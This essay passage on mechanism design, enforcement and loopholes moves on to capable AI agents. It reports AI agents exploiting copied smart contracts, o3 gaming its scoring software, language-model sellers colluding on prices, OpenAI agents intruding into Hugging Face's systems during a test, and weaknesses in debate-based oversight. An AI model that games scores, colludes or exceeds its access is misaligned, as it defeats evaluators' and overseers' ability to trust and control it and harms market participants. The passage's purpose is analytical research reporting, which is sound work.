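so the authorities have to detect more offences instead of raising the fine.

Large fines also put honest people at risk. If the authorities wrongly convict 1 per cent of honest traders, a $19 million fine costs each honest trader $190,000 on average, which may be enough to keep her out of the market. The same fine also no longer deters cheating, because a trader who obeys the rules now pays $0.01F$ on average. To deter cheating, the fine must satisfy $(0.05-0.01)F>0.95G$, so it must exceed $23.75 million.

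### Who watches the enforcers?

If an inspector catches the trader, she stands to lose $20 million, the gain plus the fine, so she would pay him up to that amount to keep quiet. Raising the fine therefore also raises the largest bribe she would offer.

A second inspector could watch the first, but he might need watching too. If every inspector needs another, enforcement would take an infinite number of them. Hurwicz named his Nobel lecture after this problem, which the Roman poet Juvenal raised about the men who guard wives.

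Hurwicz thought the chain could end in several ways. Some rules need no guardian, such as a one-way rule at a car park exit, enforced by spikes that slash the tyres of anyone driving the wrong way. A smart contract that automatically confiscates a deposit works similarly, as long as it can recognise the offence.

He also relied on people he called intervenors, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power, money or standing to restrain others. He thought they were perhaps rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose them as judges and rulers. In Dianat and Freer's laboratory auctions, nearly all the sellers who could overcharge did so at least sometimes. Anonymous players in a short experiment may behave worse than a judge with a career and reputation to protect, but the result suggests that a designer shouldn't expect to find intervenors by chance.

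Self-interest can sometimes replace ethics in keeping enforcers honest. Voters can remove an elected supervisor who tolerates corrupt inspectors, so the supervisor has a reason to control the inspectors. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials ended this with a sting operation, which advanced their own careers. He also suggested arranging three guards in a circle, where the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second.

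The circle fails if the three agree to divide the treasure, just as an auction fails when the bidders agree to divide the goods. Voters who don't notice corruption won't punish it. Hurwicz offered these cases as casual observations and accepted that a society may be unable to enforce some rules, such as Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which the authorities never enforced effectively. His argument refutes the claim that enforcement must always fail, but a designer still has to find out whether suitable people and incentives exist in her case.

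### Engineers and plumbers

Theorists prove results about a model, but a working mechanism also has to deal with whatever the model leaves out. Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, argued that economists who design markets are responsible for those details and should use computation and experiments as well as theory. His main example was the match between American medical graduates and hospitals, which he helped redesign.

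The difficulty there was that some couples want jobs in the same place. Suppose City and Lake hospitals have one post each. Anna and Ben are a couple who will accept only Anna at City and Ben at Lake. Carla would take either job but prefers City. City prefers Anna to Carla, and Lake prefers Carla to Ben. No arrangement is stable under these preferences. If the couple get the posts, Lake would rather hire Carla, and she would accept. If Carla works at Lake, she will move to the empty post at City. If she works at City, the couple can displace her, because City prefers Anna and Lake has nobody.

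There was therefore no theoretical guarantee that the redesigned match would work. Roth and his colleagues ran the new procedure on rankings from earlier years. It found a stable match every time, and the order in which it processed applicants made little difference. Fuhito Kojima, Parag Pathak and Roth supplied an explanation in *Matching with Couples* (2013), proving that a stable match becomes almost certain in large markets with relatively few couples.

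Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause that is unclear in real markets. British regions had tried different procedures for matching doctors to hospitals. Edinburgh's procedure produced stable matches and survived, while Newcastle's produced unstable ones and collapsed, but the two cities also differed in other ways. In *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets* (2000), John Kagel and Roth had people play firms and workers who could make a deal early, at a cost, or wait for a central match. Early deals became much less common when the match used Edinburgh's procedure, but not when it used Newcastle's.

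Duflo (2017), in *The Economist as Plumber*, thinks engineering isn't enough, because an engineer must know, or assume she knows, which features of the world matter. Her plumber installs the machine, watches what happens and adjusts it. In 2007 the water company in Tangiers, Morocco, offered poor households interest-free loans to connect their homes to the supply, but fewer than 10 per cent accepted. Applicants had to take documents to a municipal office, so researchers visited randomly chosen households, photocopied the papers and delivered them. The share taking the loan rose to 69 per cent, because the paperwork had deterred households that found the terms attractive.

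Field trials are less informative about cheating. They show how people respond to a new scheme, whereas the owners of the chemical plants had years to learn that they could profit by making more waste gas. Laboratory experiments are also limited to the actions that the experimenter has thought of, so subjects cannot heat the weather sensor unless the experiment gives them that option.

Adversarial testing deals with this by paying outsiders to break the mechanism in any way they can. The reward has to be large enough that they report a flaw instead of using it to steal. If someone could steal $1 million with a 5 per cent chance of losing it, the reward would have to be $950,000 to match the expected gain from theft. Many people would accept less because they are honest or fear prison.

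Testers will also miss some flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws and a team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, and an attacker needs only one that the team missed. Adding a second, equally good team raises the chance that the two together find all ten to $0.96^{10}$, or about 66 per cent, if the second team's misses are independent of the first's.

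### Precise rules and broad ones

The designer can forbid each trick that testers or cheats discover, but the theory of incomplete contracts explains why the list of forbidden tricks will never be complete. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, starts from the observation that a contract covering every circumstance costs too much to write. Just 30 circumstances that may or may not arise make more than a billion combinations, and the parties won't have thought of some that matter. Somebody therefore needs the right to decide matters the contract doesn't cover. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the asset's owner has that right. In a market, it may belong to a regulator or a court.

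Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole disputed part of this reasoning in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They argued that people who can foresee how much each outcome will be worth to them don't need to describe every circumstance beforehand, because a suitable mechanism can make them reveal the details later. But such mechanisms rely on the kind of common knowledge that Wilson distrusted. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012) that these mechanisms can fail when people are even slightly unsure what the others know. Maskin and Tirole's argument also requires the parties to foresee how much will be at stake, which Ethereum's designers failed to do when they set their penalty.

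Lawmakers often use a broad prohibition to cover what precise rules miss. In 2000 and 2001, Enron's traders exploited California's electricity market with schemes such as "Death Star", in which they scheduled power around a loop and collected payments for relieving congestion without relieving any. In 2005 Congress gave FERC, the energy regulator, the power to impose a general ban on manipulation, modelled on the law against securities fraud. FERC later used that ban against JPMorgan.

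A broad rule gives officials discretion, which they can abuse or fail to use. Duflo describes an Indonesian programme that sold subsidised rice to 17.5 million poor households and left much of the distribution to local leaders. Households received only about a third of the subsidy they were entitled to. In 378 randomly chosen villages, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues left the leaders' powers unchanged but had the government mail eligible households cards stating how much rice they could buy, so they could tell that leaders were shortchanging them. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (2018) reports that households in those villages received 26 per cent more subsidy.

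Discretion also creates uncertainty for honest firms, which may avoid useful trades because a regulator could later call them manipulation. A designer who keeps revising the rules also can't fully commit to the current ones. In Iakovlev's auditor example, even a small chance of departing from a plan can change how everyone behaves from the start.

On balance, a broad ban is still worth having where the authorities can identify offenders and recover the money, and where courts review the authorities' decisions. Regulators can reduce uncertainty about what the ban covers by publishing a list of practices that are definitely allowed. The case for a ban is weaker when the offender is anonymous or when the same body runs the market and judges its users.

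### What each repair costs

Most repairs replace one condition with another:

| Repair | Condition it removes | Condition it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction that uses only bids and asks | The operator knows the distribution of values | Buyers know enough to choose how far to underbid |
| Secret random reserve price | Bidders settle on the honest equilibrium | Bidders respond to tiny incentives and trust the draw |
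| Fines | Participants consider only legal actions | Somebody detects offences, and offenders can pay |
| Intervenors or elected supervisors | Every enforcer is honest | Some powerful people refuse bribes, or voters notice corruption |
| Simulations and field trials | The model includes every detail that matters | Past data and trial behaviour are a guide to the future |
| Rewards for finding flaws | The designers foresee every attack | Whoever finds a flaw prefers to report it |
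| Broad ban on manipulation | The rules list every forbidden action | Officials and courts use discretion well |
| Preset bid increments, as in later FCC auctions | Bidders don't put messages in the digits of their bids | Bidders don't retaliate with ordinary bids |
| Device-independent quantum protocols | Light sources and detectors behave as modelled | Random choices are unpredictable, and the devices leak nothing |
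| Reversing a theft, as with The DAO | The code has no errors | The majority reverses only the right transactions |

A repair is worth making when the condition it relies on is easier to check or more likely to hold than the one it replaces. The FCC's software can check every bid against a list of permitted increments, and a court can find out whether a trader can pay a fine. Nobody can check whether an inspector will refuse a $20 million bribe next year, so it is safer to reduce what a single inspector can sell, for example by having two departments review each case independently.

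## Can designed incentives constrain highly capable agents?

Designers usually repair a mechanism after somebody has found a way around its rules, so its safety depends partly on how well participants search for one. Here, a more capable agent is one that can examine more of the strategies actually available to it, act on what it finds, and coordinate with other agents.

Suppose a designer has proved that honesty beats every legal action, but each action outside the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being profitable. An agent that examines $n$ of these actions finds at least one profitable one with probability

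$$1-0.999^n$$

This is 9.5 per cent for an agent that examines 100 actions and 99.3 per cent for one that examines 5,000. A mechanism could therefore work for years with human participants and fail under the same rules soon after more thorough participants arrive.

The formula assumes that each action's chance of being profitable is independent of the others. If the 5,000 actions are really 100 ideas with 50 variations each, and the variations of an idea all succeed or fail together, the agent has only 100 independent chances, and the probability falls back to 9.5 per cent. But agents can also combine actions, and 100 actions make 4,950 pairs. Some attacks need two steps. Eisenberg's trades with himself at Mango Markets were useful only because he could then borrow against the profit.

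### Robbing copies of smart contracts

Smart contracts are convenient for testing this kind of search because anyone can copy a contract's code and try attacks on it without touching real money. The AI company Anthropic published such a test in December 2025, in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*. The researchers collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025, and gave copies to agents built on ten language models. A language model produces text in response to written instructions, called a prompt, and an agent is a model connected to tools that let it act. Between them, the agents robbed 207 of the copies.

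The models might have learned about some of the thefts from their training data, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts robbed after that data ended. Three of the newest models produced working attacks on 19 of them, worth $4.6 million.

Two of the models then examined 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated a user's reward also added tokens to the user's balance, so anybody could call it repeatedly and collect more. The search with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, cost $3,476, or about $1.22 a contract, so a thief would barely have covered the cost.

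Newer models are better at exploiting flaws in smart contracts. *EVMbench* (2026), by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex could exploit more than 70 per cent of a set of known flaws, compared with about a third for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. These results show that developers can no longer count on a small contract being too obscure for anyone to examine, though they don't show that agents can rob a large exchange whose code several teams have audited.

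### Raising the score without doing the task

Developers train and test AI agents by scoring their work, so an agent that can tamper with its score can raise it without doing the work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks. In one task that scored programs on their speed, the model found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned it instead of writing a fast program. On a larger set of tasks, METR found cheating in 8 of 1,087 attempts, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

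Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. A model that completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30 has a success rate of 70 per cent if the tester accepts the cheating, 50 per cent if she counts it as failure, and 62.5 per cent if she drops those tasks. In June 2026, METR's estimates of the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete varied with how METR scored cheating.

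### Sellers that keep prices high without agreeing to

Agents can also coordinate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studies a simulated market of four sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit. If they set prices only once, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.33 and each earns about 0.08. If they all charge 2.05, the price a single owner of all four would choose, each earns 0.20. A seller who cuts her price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if everyone then drops to 1.33, she earns 0.12 less per period than at 2.05, so two such periods cost her more than she gained.

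The prediction of 1.33 is correct for a single round. When sellers meet repeatedly and care about later profits, high prices can be an equilibrium too, and sellers can sustain them without breaking a rule.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) showed that simple programs could learn by trial and error, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the profit from each choice. They also learned to punish price cuts temporarily and then return gradually to high prices. However, they needed long and costly training, so it was unclear whether firms would use them.

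Language models can set prices without that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits. Both prompts set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention cooperating with a rival or that the rival was a computer. Prices rose above the competitive level of 1.47 under both prompts. They averaged 1.69 under the prompt mentioning that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and were higher under the one that repeated the importance of profit, where they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of 1.92.

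The agents also wrote plans for themselves, some of which warned against price wars. To test whether these warnings mattered, Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average. This small effect is evidence that the written plans influenced prices.

When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the prompt that stressed profit, the average price was 1.79. The two sellers made 43 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly could have made. The newer model was much better at reasoning, but it still set prices above the competitive level.

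Real markets have more variety than two copies of one model, which may make high prices harder to sustain. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with agents built on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one that considers only immediate profit | 10% |
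| Two with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one adaptive Q-learning program | 8% |
| Patient agents built on a larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Lee's results are less reassuring about the effect of having more sellers. With four sellers and 20 runs for each mix of models, markets of Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini agents 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where customers stopped buying. Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average, though a market with one seller from each developer's model was less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible,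 so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

Prices can depend on how a firm sets up its agent as well as on which model it uses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller takes every customer and most ordinary learning programs end up pricing near cost. Language-model agents that were given the full price history and set one price each period could keep prices high. When the agents were instead given a summary of their own profits and occasionally issued a set of probabilities over prices, competition between them drove prices down. An inspector who read only the prompts could miss this difference.

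Agents may also collude openly if they can talk. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes a simulated market in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to set price floors. The prompts gave each agent the single goal of maximising profit, so the result is weaker evidence about agents that are also instructed to obey the law.

Such instructions may not be enough, though. Lee describes experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a prompt forbidding collusion did not reduce it, but external enforcement did. A designer can't easily avoid the problem by choosing a collusion-proof mechanism either, because Goldberg and Hartline's posted prices can achieve little when goods are scarce.

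### Whom does a fine punish?

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, propose using the economics of employers and employees to manage AI agents. In their example, a mine owner can't see how hard a worker digs. Digging hard raises the chance of a $2,000 find, rather than a $500 one, from one third to two thirds. A $100 bonus for the better find persuades the worker to dig hard and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

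A $100 bonus motivates a worker because the worker wants money. An AI system responds to a bonus or a fine only if its training or instructions make it pursue money. Even then, an agent whose only asset is a small blockchain account may be unable to pay a fine large enough to deter it.

Reputation has a similar weakness. A company that cheats may lose customers for years, but an agent that runs for one task has no later customers to lose, and somebody can start another copy under a new name. Making agents care more about the future could strengthen the effect of reputation, but in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, patient agents kept prices high, while two agents that cared only about immediate profit charged almost exactly the competitive price.

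The law can instead punish the company that runs the agent. A company facing a large fine has a reason to test its agents, limit what they can access and switch them off when they misbehave. Incentives of this kind already restrain capable organisations. A large bank employs thousands of clever people who could look for loopholes, yet it mostly keeps its contracts because courts, regulators and customers can punish it for breaking them.

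That argument is strong when the company controls its agent, but weaker when the agent does something the company neither wanted nor foresaw. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. A company may also benefit from pricing behaviour it never requested, and under competition law, collusion is generally illegal only if there is an agreement. It can also be hard to decide whom to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents led prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced slightly below them.

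An employee may refuse or report an illegal order, while copies of a model given the same instructions are likely to respond alike. This similarity can make enforcement easier. If 10,000 copies commit the same offence and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught, the authorities will almost certainly catch at least one, and the developer can then correct them all.

It also makes copies poor supervisors of one another. Suppose three evaluators vote on whether a piece of work is acceptable, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single evaluator, if they share a model and always make the same mistakes.

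Developers are building markets in which agents hire and pay each other. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 12 systems and standards for such markets. Seven limited the acceptance of faulty work only under extra conditions, and five did not limit it at all, though some of these only handle payments. A contract can correctly release money when an authorised evaluator approves a job, even if nobody has good evidence that the work meets the agreed requirements. A proof about the contract then covers the payment but not the evaluator's decision to approve the job.

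### Do AI agents bid honestly?

More capable agents may still be easier to design for in one respect. People often misreport even when honesty is their best strategy, and an agent that recognises its best strategy is more likely to behave as the theory assumes.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older models bid in second-price auctions with values from 0 to 49. All four bid too low, by an average of 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5.3 for Gemma 3 27B. In an ascending auction, those averages fell to 0.1 and 0.3. The agents were not told when rivals dropped out, so they can't have improved by watching their rivals. In a school-matching task, a short explanation of why it was safe to rank schools honestly cut the average error in the rankings from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. Similar explanations have had only a small effect on people.

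In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory predicts when bidders had private values. People in comparable second-price auctions tend to bid too high. So the condition that participants understand their best action is already easier to meet with some AI agents than with people.

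Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran what they call a VCG-style auction 30 times with each of two models. Only one item was for sale, so it was a second-price auction and did not test the package bids that make VCG vulnerable to collusion. With Llama 4 Scout, the winning bidder bid its exact value of 90 every time. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the winning bidder bid its exact value only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the right bidder in every auction, so checking only who won would not have revealed the difference.

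*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The VCG theorem assumes that each participant has one true valuation, but a language model's preferences can depend on its prompt. If an agent values a contract at 100 when its prompt stresses winning and at 70 when the prompt stresses saving money, it is unclear which report would be honest. The objection is strong when a user gives an agent vague aims and leaves it to work out what things are worth, but much weaker when the user supplies a figure, as in the auction experiments.

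None of these experiments gave the bidders a way to act outside the auction's rules, such as by losing Ben's envelope. When agents can take only actions the rules allow, the theorem's prediction becomes more accurate as they get better at finding the best one. The same skill may help them find actions outside the rules when those are available.

### Searching for loopholes before launch

Designers can run these searches too. If checking a contract costs $1.22, its developer has little excuse for not checking it before people deposit money in it.

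How much this helps depends on the number of possible actions and on whether the designer and the attacker examine the same ones. Suppose the formal model of a mechanism omits a million possible actions, of which 1,000 are profitable. A designer who examines 5,000 at random will find about five profitable actions and can block them. An attacker who independently examines 5,000 at random still has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one of the rest. If he instead uses the same AI model as the designer and it tries the same 5,000 actions, he finds nothing. If only 10,000 actions are possible, the designer can check them all.

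Searching before launch is therefore most useful for small mechanisms with few connections to the outside world. A designer can test a short contract against every sequence of a few instructions. But searching the code behind Polymarket's weather bets would not have revealed that the sensor was beside a public road.

The designer can search for attacks first, but an attacker can search again a year later with a better model. This is especially dangerous for contracts that nobody can alter after launch. A developer who can still change the code or move the money should repeat the search whenever a stronger model appears.

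### Debate before a judge

Some AI researchers hope to give AI agents opposing incentives so that people can check claims they couldn't evaluate alone. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems give competing answers to a question and take turns arguing before a human judge picks the winner. Because the debate is zero-sum, each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

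Suppose one system claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, when the true total is 49,000. Its opponent asks for the total of each half. If the two answers add up to 50,000, at least one of them is false. The opponent picks a half with a false total and asks for the totals of its two halves. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can catch the lie by looking up that number instead of adding up the whole list.

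The 2018 theorem generalises this. If both systems play perfectly, a judge whose work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way. With one system instead of two, the judge could confirm only answers that have a short proof. Those questions form the class NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller than PSPACE.

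Perfect play is a demanding condition. The opponent in the example has to know which half is false, which is easy with a sum. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments in which the false part is hard to find. Suppose a dishonest system offers an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The opponent can say that there is probably a mistake, but if it has to name the step, it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so the dishonest system nearly always wins.

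Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed the difficulty in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their version of debate, an honest system can win with a reasonable amount of computing even if its opponent uses vastly more. The guarantee applies to questions that the honest system could work through in steps a person can check, so it excludes questions where a system has reached the right answer but can't lay out such steps.

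The same three researchers relaxed this condition in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. If it gives each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9 per cent, and treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$$

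so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. The first system can challenge an estimate, and the debate then continues on that smaller claim.

This guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that slightly different estimates would not change the conclusion much. The 1,000-step argument is unstable, because raising each estimate from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the overall probability from 37 to 90 per cent. An honest system with a long, unstable argument may therefore be unable to win, even if it is right. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

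The judge's time seems to be a smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for the problems debate can settle in principle, the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the debate, and that part grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

The judge's accuracy is a bigger problem. The proofs assume that he decides the last small question correctly, or at least that his errors don't favour one side. If he wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 false statements, a system that can predict his reactions and considers 5,000 false statements has a 99.3 per cent chance of finding one he will accept, by the same calculation as for loopholes. The opponent can try to explain the mistake, but that works only if the judge understands the explanation.

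Collusion should be less of a danger in a debate than in a market, because two debaters have no joint profit to share. But this holds only if winning is all they care about. If both would prefer the judge to believe the same false answer, neither has a reason to expose it.

Experiments have given debate some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without help, while language-model judges were right 76 and 48 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, partly by choosing the best of several candidate arguments. This suggests that a modest search for convincing arguments helps the honest debater more than the dishonest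 one, but the experiment did not test a search through thousands of arguments.

The benefit of debate may depend on the debaters having information that the judge lacks. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Judges did better with debate than with advice from a single system that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where everyone had the same information.
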